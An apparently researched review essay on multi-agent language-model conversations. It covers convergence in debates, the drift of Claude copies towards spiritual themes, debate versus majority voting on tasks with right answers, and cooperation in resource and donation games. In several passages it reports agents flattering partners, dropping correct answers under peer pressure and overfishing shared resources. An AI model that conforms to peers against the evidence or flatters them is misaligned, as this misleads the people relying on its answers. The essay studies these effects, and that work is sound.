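Suppose there are only two coordinates. In self-play, A ends at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0), so they are 10 apart. When they debate each other, A ends at (2, 6) and B at (5, 2). They are now √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart, a contraction of 50%. A moved 2 of the 10 units towards B's self-play endpoint, a pull of 0.2, while B moved 5 units towards A's, a pull of 0.5. A therefore influenced B more than B influenced A. A also moved 6 units sideways, which brought it no closer to B's self-play endpoint. Ko and Geiping call this off-axis drift, which here is 6/10 = 0.6.

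Mixed debates usually brought the two models closer together, but the distance between them shrank by only 23.6% on average. The distance between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano shrank by 68.0%, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than in self-play. The average covers 17 results from 16 different pairs, because the pair of Grok and Qwen appears twice.

Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull towards its partners, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. Haiku also pulled each of its five partners more than they pulled it, although the difference was only 0.042 with Qwen. Ko and Geiping describe Haiku as a strong attractor and GPT-4.1 nano as especially malleable. But the only partner listed for GPT-4.1 nano is GPT-4o mini, from the same company, so the evidence doesn't show whether it is malleable in general or only moves easily towards closely related models.

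Every model drifted further sideways than it moved towards its partner, with average off-axis drifts from 0.73 to 0.89. Some of this is probably chance, because no two debates end in the same place. Chance can also produce a positive pull. Suppose B has no influence on A, and A's debates end at (0, 6) half the time and at (0, −6) the other half. B's self-play endpoint is (10, 0). If A ends at the same point in self-play and mixed-play, its measured pull is 0. If it ends at opposite points, its pull is 72/136, or 0.53. The average is 0.26, about the same as Haiku's score. Researchers could estimate this effect by running a second set of self-play debates and scoring them as if they were mixed.

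Contraction doesn't have this problem, because two new self-play endpoints would be about as far apart on average as the first two. But some contraction occurs only because the agents were in the same conversation. Two agents in one debate respond to each other's points, so their last replies may both be about, say, school budgets, while two self-play endpoints come from separate debates that may have gone in different directions.

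### Similar style, different stance

Ko and Geiping also had another language model rate eight traits in every reply on a scale from 0 to 1. Haiku scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.331, and Qwen was next highest at 0.116. Grok disagreed and rebutted most. Nemotron scored highest for intensity (0.843), high for agreement (0.837) and near zero for rebuttal (0.028).

These habits spread to partners. Models commented on the conversation more when they debated Haiku than when they debated themselves, and they became more flattering when paired with GPT-4o mini, Qwen or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These ratings don't depend on distances between endpoints, so they are separate evidence that Haiku influences its partners.

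After every turn, the researchers asked each agent to rate its support for the statement from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned. GPT agents that were supposed to oppose a statement sometimes became more supportive of it. Grok kept an extreme stance throughout. Its replies became more similar to its opponent's in content and wording, but the two remained on opposite sides.

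Two replies can be similar as text but express opposite views, because stance makes up only a small part of a reply. "The evidence on rent control is strong, so cities should adopt it" and "The evidence on rent control is weak, so cities should avoid it" have nearly the same subject, vocabulary and structure. A text-comparison model would probably place them close together, although they recommend opposite policies. Two debaters can also adopt each other's habits, such as summarising the opponent's case before answering it, without changing their conclusions. An engineer who used the distance between texts to detect agreement between agents would miss a persistent dispute.

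Two agents may also accept the same conclusion but write very differently, so a large distance between their replies is poor evidence of disagreement. Asking agents directly about their stance avoids both errors, but their answers to a questionnaire may not match what they would do.

### Why conversations drift

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposed in 2025 that the bliss attractor results from small biases that build up over a conversation. In Ko and Geiping's summary of the argument, each copy reflects a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as warm as the starting point (1.1³⁰). This would explain why a tendency barely visible in one answer can dominate a long conversation, and why copies that could leave after seven turns typically didn't reach the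 spiritual stage. It doesn't explain where the first bias comes from, or why the result was bliss rather than, for example, escalating jokes.

Conversations can also escalate without a second model. Anthropic tested what happened when a user repeatedly sent Claude Mythos Preview only the word "hi". The replies grew into long serial stories over 50 to 100 turns and eventually shrank to one or two emoji. The user gave the model nothing to amplify, so any feedback must have come from the model's own earlier replies, which were still in its prompt. In an informal one-off test, the older Claude Opus 3 emphasised the meditative rhythm of the repeated greeting.

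The first bias may come from assistant training, which teaches a model to be warm, curious and agreeable. When a human user asks for a recipe or a bug fix, the request limits how much these habits shape the conversation. Two assistants without a task have little to do except be warm and curious with each other. The changes between Claude generations fit this explanation, as does the experiment by Brockers and colleagues, in which training models on different Telegram messages changed the opinions they drifted towards. But new generations may also differ in the text they learned from, and Anthropic had published the bliss finding before it released the 4.5 models. It could have trained the behaviour out, deliberately or as a side effect of discouraging flattery.

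Long conversations may instead weaken the effects of assistant training. Ko and Geiping describe work by Lu and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to the assistant persona. Models drifted away from this persona in extended conversations, especially when they reflected on themselves. If this drift explains the bliss pattern, the copies were becoming less like a trained assistant, whereas the feedback account implies that they were becoming exaggerated versions of one. Researchers could test the two explanations by measuring this activity as a conversation turns spiritual.

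The training text is another possible source. It contains science fiction about thinking machines, mystical poetry and many goodbyes, and a model that predicts text may continue whichever of these its prompt most resembles. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models that repeatedly paraphrased a text soon alternated between two versions, which they attributed to the self-reinforcing nature of next-word prediction. The same mechanism could well produce loops of single emoji. The training text explains the differences between models less well, because companies train on much of the same public text.

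These explanations are compatible. The text could supply the theme, assistant training could make it more likely, and feedback could strengthen it. To find out how much each contributes, an experimenter could start with a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't had assistant training, and make three changes one at a time:

| Change | If feedback between partners matters most | If assistant training matters most | If the training text matters most |
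|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite each message in flat prose before the partner sees it | escalation slows or stops | theme still appears | theme still appears |
| Give copies of the base model different assistant training | all versions escalate | theme changes with the training | theme stays the same |
| Use the base model without assistant training | escalation continues | theme disappears | theme remains |

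Rewriting the messages is the easiest of these tests, because it needs no access to a model's training. The experimenter would have to remove only the warmth and enthusiasm from each message, keeping its facts and questions. The agent's own earlier messages would need the same edit, since the "hi" experiment suggests that a model can build on its own words. The base model is harder to test fairly, because it needs a prompt that looks like a transcript of two speakers, and the style of that transcript may itself suggest a theme.

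### What a recurring theme reveals

A model gives up nothing by talking about cosmic unity in a free conversation, so the theme is weak evidence of what it values. When Anthropic gave copies of Opus 4 the option to leave, they usually left before reaching the spiritual stage. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were steering towards bliss as a goal, though it doesn't prove they were indifferent to it, since a polite goodbye may also be a trained habit.

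In the same system card, Anthropic reported a test that is closer to measuring values. It offered pairs of tasks to Opus 4 and asked it to complete whichever it preferred. The model ranked 87.2% of harmful tasks below doing nothing, but showed no consistent preference between topics. A similar test could offer a choice between continuing a spiritual conversation and finishing a piece of work, then make the consequences of continuing progressively worse, for example by having the delay harm a user. If a model kept choosing the conversation across many such situations, that would be much better evidence that it values the conversation than if it drifted into one when it had nothing else to do.

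The theme is also weak evidence that the models experience anything. Anthropic showed transcripts of the conversations to Opus 4 and asked for its interpretation. Its response expressed wonder and described the conversations as joyful states, if any experience was present. However, Opus 4 had only the text and no access to what had happened inside the copies that wrote it. The same training also shaped both the conversations and its description of them, so the description is not independent evidence. Calling a state joyful also does not show that a model seeks it out, since the model might describe many other conversations in the same way. Anthropic considers a link between expressed emotions and experience possible but unclear.

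Recurring themes are more informative about a model's defaults, meaning what it tends to do when its instructions leave the choice open. Anthropic is unsure whether the differences it found are personalities in a meaningful sense or trained stylistic tendencies, but either could be stable enough to predict behaviour. Haiku 4.5, for example, commented on the conversation itself in both Anthropic's free conversations and Ko and Geiping's debates, although the two studies used different prompts, partners and methods of measurement.

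Defaults matter in practice because agents that work together for a long time can finish their instructions while the conversation is still running. They may then thank each other, comment on their collaboration or exchange farewells while the operator pays for every reply. An explicit way to stop would prevent some of this, but not the drift in Anthropic's behaviour tests, where Claude changed the subject while it still had a task. There the change interrupted a harmful plan, but the same drift could distract an agent from a required safety check.

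## Group discussion of questions that have a right answer

When agents argue about the Ship of Theseus or drift into talk of cosmic unity, nobody can tell whether they have moved closer to the truth. With a maths problem that has a known solution, an experimenter can score the agents before and after they talk. The discussion may have been useful if agreement and accuracy both rise, but if only agreement rises, the agents only echoed one another.

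### Debate between copies of a model

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described a procedure that many later studies have adopted:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasoning.
2. The program copies the other agents' replies into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. It repeats this exchange for a set number of rounds.
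4. The group's answer is the one that most agents give at the end.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed that there were 40 rubies and 225 gems in total. The other calculated 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and a total of 595. After reading this, the first agent corrected the rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, it accepted 595.

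Debate among three ChatGPT agents over two rounds raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, on grade-school maths problems from 77.0% to 85.0%, and on the knowledge test MMLU from 63.9% to 71.1%. Sometimes the group found the right answer even though every agent had started with a wrong one, which a vote on the opening answers could not have done. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

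These results come from a 2023 model, on tasks that are much easier for newer models. They also don't show how much the discussion helped. A majority vote among three agents scored 81.0% on the grade-school problems, and debate scored four points higher, a difference about the size of the standard error. Debate also used at least twice as many model calls as voting.

### Voting without discussion

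Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two sources of improvement. They had five agents answer privately, took a majority vote, and compared it with a vote after the agents had read and responded to each other's answers. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
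| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Private votes beat votes taken after discussion for both models, but Qwen's whole gap after two rounds comes from the arithmetic benchmark. There, its private vote was right 99% of the time and its vote after two rounds only 76%. With arithmetic excluded, Qwen's two methods score 73.2% and 73.4%, while Llama's private vote stays about 2.5 points ahead. It is therefore safer to conclude that discussion added nothing to the vote on average than that it usually does harm. Similarly, *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate systems on nine benchmarks and found that debate did not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods.

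### Why talk might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. In a fair game, for example, a gambler's money goes up and down, but the gambler can't expect to leave with more than they brought.

Each agent's belief can be modeled as an urn of balls. Five agents each start with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each answers correctly 60% of the time. In each round, an agent sees all five answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball for each. On average three answers are right and two are wrong, which leaves nine balls out of 15 for the right answer, still 60%. If four answers are right, the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. Over many discussions these changes cancel out.

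A vote on the private answers does better than this. If the five agents err independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

Voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68.3% before the agents talk. After one round of discussion in the urn model, a new vote is right slightly less often, 67.5% of the time, because the agents have all read the same answers and now tend to make the same mistakes. If the agents copied each other until they all agreed, as in the voter model, accuracy would fall back to 60%.

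The argument assumes that every answer adds one ball, however good its reasoning. An agent that can recognise a sound solution, as one eventually did with the gems, would give it more weight, and accuracy would rise. The theorem describes agents that can't tell good arguments from bad ones, and only experiments can show whether real models are like that. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Qwen's arithmetic results fit the theorem less well. After five rounds the group was right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for one agent alone, which suggests that discussion lowered accuracy.

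### When agents share their mistakes

Voting improves accuracy only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. Suppose five copies each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. If they answer every question independently, the majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If they all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, this falls to 64.1%. Adding more copies could never raise it above 80%, because extra votes help only on the independent half.

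Shared misconceptions can even make voting worse than asking once. For example, a model might answer two-choice questions correctly 90% of the time on the easy half and 30% on the hard half, which is again 60% overall. A vote of five copies would be right on 99.1% of the easy questions but only 16.3% of the hard ones, for an average of 57.7%. Voting amplifies whatever the model usually answers, so the theorem in *Debate or Vote* showing that voting helps assumes that the right answer is the most likely one.

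Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, worked out what discussion does to such groups. In their theory, an agent reads the question x and the messages z₁ to zₙ, infers an underlying idea θ, and answers from it. The weight it gives an idea is

P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

Each message multiplies the odds an agent gives to an idea. If an agent starts out favouring the right idea by 100 to 1, and each message from a mistaken peer fits the wrong idea twice as well as the right one, seven such messages multiply the odds of the wrong idea by 2⁷, or 128, and the agent switches sides.

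Estornell and Liu use this formula to prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the idea the agents find most likely falls to zero. Enough similar replies outweigh the question itself, and expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. The formula treats every message as separate evidence, even when all the messages come from copies with the same training. The same double counting occurs in DeGroot's averaging model. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a group settles on a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold, much as in the majority-following model.

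Estornell and Liu tried to prevent this by editing the messages between rounds. Their program kept replies that differed from each other and stayed close to the question, and had a model list and correct the errors in them. Six GPT-3.5 agents then scored 79% on high-school MMLU questions, compared with 74% in ordinary debate and 73% for a single agent. Part of the improvement may come from extra computation, because the correction step needs many more calls to the model and the main comparison doesn't include a vote on private answers.

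### Right answers that turn wrong

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Debate produced lower accuracy than a vote on the agents' opening answers in all ten groups on commonsense questions, in seven on MMLU and in four on grade-school maths. Many of the changes are small enough to be chance, but some are not, such as the fall from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU in the group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents. The group with one agent of each model improved on MMLU from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6%.

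More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. Agents abandoned correct answers most often when no other agent agreed with them. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not reduce how often they abandoned correct ones.

Raw counts of this kind depend on how many right answers there were to lose. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple condition. Let w be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, r the chance that a right agent becomes wrong, and p the share who are right now. Accuracy rises only if

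(1 − p)w > pr, or p < w/(w + r)

Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability w = 0.2, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability r = 0.1. Groups that start below 67% accuracy then improve, and groups that start above it get worse. A group that starts at 60% rises to 62% after a round, but one that starts at 80% falls to 76%, even though each wrong agent is twice as likely to change as each right one. This may explain why the same procedure helps on one benchmark and hurts on another. High starting accuracy can't explain the result for three Mistral agents in Wynn and colleagues' study, which fell from 33.6% on MMLU to 24.4%, about the score of random guessing.

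*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* measures the pressure more directly, because the researchers script the other agents. Its benchmark uses 3,299 multiple-choice questions to measure how often a model that answers correctly alone gives a wrong answer after seeing six peers' answers. Across the largest models of five families, this happened in 23.5% of cases when the peers were wrong, and in 31.3% when the peers were wrong after answering earlier questions correctly. The two rates were 24.4% and 37.9% for GPT-4o, and 10.0% and 15.3% for Llama 3.1 405B. The higher rate is not simply a sign of weakness, because it is reasonable to trust a source with a good record.

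In another condition, the peers gave wrong answers to the earlier questions and the right answer to the last one. Models that had answered correctly on their own then answered wrongly in 47.2% of cases. The study counts this as conformity, but distrust is a better name because these models rejected the majority's answer. The 69.9% rate for Llama 3 70B cited in the discussion of majority pressure comes from this condition.

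Asking a model to double-check its answer had mixed effects. With peers that had been reliable before, Llama 3 70B's error rate fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, but Qwen2 72B's rose from 30.5% to 45.0%.

### Groups and single agents with equal computing effort

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting in 23 open models. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine replies, so the researchers set them against a vote on nine independent replies from the same model:

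| Task | One reply | Debate | Vote on nine replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single reply but not the vote, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens because the agents had to read each other's messages. Unlike Wynn and colleagues, Ferreira and colleagues found that discussion corrected more answers than it spoiled (7.6% of cases versus 4.0%). In a separate test with mixed teams, nearly all of the improvement came from the first exchange.

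Measurement may account for some of the disagreement between studies. Debaters often quote another agent's answer before giving their own, so a scoring program that reads only the first answer will record the other agent's answer as theirs. Long debates can also fill the prompt until a model has no room to reply, and the scorer then marks the empty reply as an error. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this second problem, and the gap was 0.06 points afterwards.

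Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons, across nine published studies of multi-agent systems, in which a group beat a single quick answer. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single model's answer was chosen by a vote among several attempts. On average, groups scored 4.2 points lower than baselines that used repeated sampling or matched resources. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The gap also depends on what the experimenter holds equal. When Tran and Kiela matched the number of thinking tokens, groups trailed by only 0.7 points.

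Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The debate scored 56.7%. A vote on 16 independent answers scored 58.1%, a difference well within chance, and used about 30% fewer tokens. When every peer message was replaced with one about an unrelated question, the debaters still scored 55.0%, so what their peers wrote barely mattered.

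But discussion had a large effect on agreement. The debaters were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Experimenters can see this echo effect only because they know the right answers. The effect also deprives operators of a useful warning, since disagreement among the private answers could have alerted them that a question was hard.

### Teams of different models

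Models from different companies might make different mistakes, which should help both voting and debate. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three different models. During debate, these mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. Yet the mixed teams averaged 88.4% after debate, slightly below the 89.4% they reached by voting on nine independent replies. In 19 cases, weak or middling teams beat their own best member by at least ten points after debating. In those same cases, voting produced a larger average gain than debate, 16.4 points compared with 13.5.

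Diversity did not make up for weak members. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7%, and teams of three weak ones scored 75.6%. Giving copies of one model different personalities lowered accuracy on most tasks. Nearly identical personalities did the most harm, so the harm seems to come from playing a role at all, and variety offsets some of it.

These models are all fairly small. Ferreira and colleagues chose them because debate has little room to improve the strongest models' results on such benchmarks. Few studies have tested whether frontier models gain from discussing questions they still get wrong.

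### When agents know different things

If every agent reads the same prompt, their messages cannot add evidence about the answer that was not already in the prompt. Discussion may still help a model think for longer, but the model could also do that alone. The case for discussion is much stronger when each agent has facts that the others need.

Psychologists study group discussion with a hidden profile, a problem in which the facts everyone shares point to a wrong choice and the facts held by individuals, once pooled, reveal the right one. According to *Consilience* (2026), a meta-analysis found that human groups spend more time on what everyone already knows than on what only some members know, and solve the problem less often than groups whose members all have the full information. For language models, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent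 LLMs* (2025) suggests checking that a task is fair by confirming that agents with all the facts are right at least 80% of the time, and that agents with partial facts are right no more than 20% of the time before they talk.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B four shared facts that favoured a decoy, and gave each copy two of six further facts that favoured the right choice out of four:

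| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Debate among five agents with partial facts | 18.2% |
| Vote of five agents with partial facts | 7.7% |
| Vote on 30 replies from partial facts | 1.0% |
| Debate in which the messages concern other questions | 24.8% |

Agents did better here by debating than by voting, even when voting used almost as many tokens. Adding votes only made the shared error more certain. But the debaters still did worse than random guessing, which would score 25%. Together, the agents mentioned all of their private facts on only 6.0% of the questions. When an agent and its four peers all named the decoy, the agent switched away from it just 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% when the messages were about something else. Those irrelevant messages contained nothing that could point to the right choice, so they probably did better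 because they led agents to abandon the decoy.

A stronger reasoner was no better at sharing facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B solved all 50 of its test questions when it had every fact and none when the facts were split between agents, and 94% of the text it wrote was private reasoning. Both models are small and dated, so newer ones may well pool facts more reliably. If the facts fit into one prompt, though, the obvious solution is to give them all to a single agent. Discussion is useful only when they don't fit or some agents aren't allowed to see them.

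### Evidence that can be checked

An outside check on changed answers lets discussion help groups that are already more accurate. In the earlier example, discussion corrects a wrong answer with probability 0.2 and spoils a right one with probability 0.1, so it helps only when fewer than 67% of the initial answers are right. If a check lets every correction through but blocks nine in ten of the harmful changes, the chance of spoiling a right answer falls to 0.01, and the threshold rises to 95%.

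Choi and colleagues tested the ideal version, in which the program froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen2.5 7B's average rose from about 71% to 83% after five rounds of debate, compared with 77% for voting. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, and it gives the debaters a large advantage. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, at least one will be right in 99% of cases, so a perfect checker would make almost any method look good. When agents instead kept answers that matched the majority's, two rounds of debate scored 76%, no better than a plain vote.

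In software tasks, an agent can check an answer by running a program and showing the others the result. In a small trial, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for 80 Python tasks among agents and added such a check. Groups that exchanged relevant messages scored 8.7 points higher than groups that received irrelevant ones, but the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 18.8 points. A larger trial would also need to test a single agent with the same facts and check, since the check alone might produce most of the gain.

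## Games with payoffs: when talk leads to cooperation

Agents that discuss a maths problem all do well if the group finds the right answer. In many other exchanges, one agent can benefit at another's expense, and a promise to cooperate may be worthless because the agent that makes it can gain by breaking it. Experimenters study such situations with games that award points, which lets them compare what agents say with what they do.

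### When retaliation can sustain cooperation

A common version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Bicchieri's, except that a lone defector earns 5 instead of 4. Two cooperators still earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone cooperator earns 0.

Defecting always pays more in a single meeting, but the calculation changes if the players are likely to meet again. Suppose that the game continues after each round with probability δ, and that both players follow a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect in every later round. A player who keeps to the rule expects to earn

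3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, which comes to

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ ½

A defector gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every round that follows, so an average of one further round is enough to cancel the gain. But if both players know which round is the last, nothing deters them from defecting in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then brings no future reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters often hide the number of rounds for this reason.

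Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible, but constant mutual defection is also stable, since neither player gains by cooperating alone. A player therefore has to guess which kind of partner it has. Suppose the partner follows the retaliation rule with probability p and otherwise always defects. With δ = 0.6, following the rule earns more than always defecting only if p is above 50%. With δ = 0.9, p only has to exceed 1/17, or about 6%.

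### What a costless message can do

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. Cheap talk works well in a pure coordination game, such as two diners trying to meet at the same restaurant. If one says "I'm going to Luigi's" and the other believes it, both do best by going there, and the speaker has no reason to lie.

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a promise to cooperate carries no information. If the listener cooperates, a speaker who plans to defect earns 5 points instead of 1, and a speaker who plans to cooperate earns 3 instead of 0, so both would make the same promise. Even a listener who believed it would earn more by defecting.

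Repetition makes talk useful. A dishonest player still has a reason to promise cooperation and then defect once, so a listener should be somewhat suspicious of the promise. But when δ is high, a listener needs very little confidence to try cooperating, and the partner's next move will expose a lie. Players can also use messages to agree on what counts as cooperation, such as how many fish each may catch, which is close to a pure coordination problem.

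A language model does not necessarily reason like the players in this theory. Any promise it makes stays in its prompt, which may make it more likely to act as promised even when breaking the promise would bring a higher payoff.

### A shared resource that can collapse

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five copies of one model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

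The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 per agent. If one agent takes an extra ton, 49 tons remain and grow to only 98. The group has to catch two tons less the next month to refill the lake, and the greedy agent's share of that cut is 0.4 tons. An agent therefore gains by overfishing unless the others react to it. If all five take 12 tons a month, the fish are gone in the third month.

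GPT-4o kept the resource from running out for the full year in 53% of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most other models exhausted it within two months. The 15 runs covered three versions of the game, about fish, sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river. All three use the same equations and payoffs, but the story affected the results. GPT-4o succeeded in all five fishing runs, one pasture run and two pollution runs. Opus did best with the pasture, where it succeeded in four of five runs, and never succeeded with pollution.

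Piatti and colleagues also removed the discussion for the four models that had succeeded in more than 10% of runs. The table gives the average survival time in months, first with discussion and then without it.

| Model | Fishing | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 / 12.0 | 6.6 / 4.0 | 9.2 / 2.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.0 / 12.0 | 2.0 / 2.8 | 5.8 / 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 / 10.5 | 10.2 / 2.3 | 1.0 / 3.8 |
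| Qwen 110B | 6.6 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 3.6 / 3.0 |

On average, groups lasted about a month longer with discussion, but chance could explain a difference of that size (p = 0.11), and the silent groups lasted longer in five of the twelve comparisons. The effect on restraint was clearer. Individual harvests exceeded the sustainable level about 24% of the time with discussion and 45% without it. Even so, GPT-4o's silent fishing groups survived every time although nearly a third of their catches were too large, presumably because smaller catches made up for them.

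Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo sort the agents' remarks into categories. It classed 54% as negotiation, 45% as sharing information or proposing solutions, and 1% as excuses or punishments. Its finer labels matched a human check 72% of the time. In one transcript, a fisherman notices that the group has caught 49 tons, warns that this is close to the limit, and suggests a collective cap. Another proposes 40 tons. Agents that had taken too much tended to avoid the subject instead of arguing for a larger share. The agents mostly used talk to set a limit that everyone could follow, as the theory of cheap talk would suggest, and rarely made threats.

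Agreeing on a low catch can be wasteful, though. GPT-4o's and GPT-4 Turbo's fishing groups both survived in every run, but GPT-4o's caught only 59% of what the lake could have yielded, compared with 91% for GPT-4 Turbo's.

### Failures of arithmetic and failures of will

An agent may overfish because it is selfish or because it can't work out the sustainable limit. The GovSim results suggest that the weaker models overfish mainly for the second reason. Piatti and colleagues asked each model alone how much it would harvest. How often a model chose a sustainable amount accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. Even the best model chose a sustainable amount in only about 30% of cases.

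The researchers then added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months. Claude 3 Haiku's fishing groups went from collapsing in the first month to surviving the full year in every run. Piatti and colleagues present this as universalization, a form of moral reasoning based on the question "what if everybody did that?" But the added sentence also states the sustainable limit, so the agents no longer had to calculate it. A fairer test of the moral reasoning would give some agents only the limit and others only the question.

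Another test introduced a selfish agent. Four GPT-4o agents managed a shared resource for three months before a fifth joined, with instructions to make money and not to care whether any fish were left. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. All the fishing groups still survived. In one of them, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and cut back after the others discussed it, so talk can restrain a greedy member. But all the pasture and pollution groups, which had struggled even before the newcomer arrived, collapsed.

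These results are out of date, because every model in the study is from 2024 or earlier and newer ones are far better at arithmetic and planning. If the early failures came from poor calculation, current models should avoid many of them, but better calculation won't help where defecting is in an agent's interest. Researchers have since used GovSim to test institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in the simulation and cites other 2026 work on elected leaders and reputation.

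### Strategies inherited as text

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied cooperation that grows without conversation between the players. Twelve copies of a model start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can't return the favour, and the donor can gain from giving only if a reputation for generosity brings gifts from others.

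The donor sees what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and what share that partner's partner had given one round earlier. If everyone always gives everything, the average agent ends with 30,720 units, and if nobody gives, everyone ends with 10. But each gift makes the donor poorer and a rival richer, and only the richer half of the agents survives into the next generation.

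Strategies pass between generations as text, which holds everything the population learns. Every agent writes its strategy in one sentence before it plays. After the game, the six richest agents stay, and six new copies of the model read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write modified versions of the strategies.

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, giving rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. One Claude strategy from the first generation opened with a gift of 40%. One from the tenth opened with 62%, then gave 19 points more than a weighted average of the gifts it could see, up to a cap of 89%. If everyone in view had given 62%, its next gift would be 81%, so a population of such agents would quickly reach the cap. The same strategy would still give 25% to a recipient that had given nothing. GPT-4o's opening gift fell from 20% to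 6% between the two strategies they quote. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents often became more generous for a few generations before cooperation crashed.

Vallinder and Hughes call Claude's success reliable, but cooperation failed to develop in two of its five runs. First-generation agents gave 44% and 47% on average in those two, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. These figures fit the idea that cooperation can't develop in a population if early generosity is below a threshold, much like the minimum value of p in the repeated dilemma. The evidence is thin, however, because the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten even if early generosity made no difference.

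The cause of the rise is also unclear. The rules may have rewarded generous agents, or the model may write a more generous sentence whenever it revises one. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that Vallinder and Hughes's design can't rule out the effect of revision, and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to address it. An experimenter could test for this effect in the donation game by picking the survivors at random. If giving still rose, selection would not be the cause.

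### Withholding and punishing

A population of unconditional givers is easy to exploit, so the agents need some way to treat free riders worse, most simply by giving them less. But a small gift may come from a free rider or from a fair agent responding to one. A donor can tell the difference only if it also knows how the recipient's last partner had behaved. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record from three steps to one, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and disappeared among Gemini agents.

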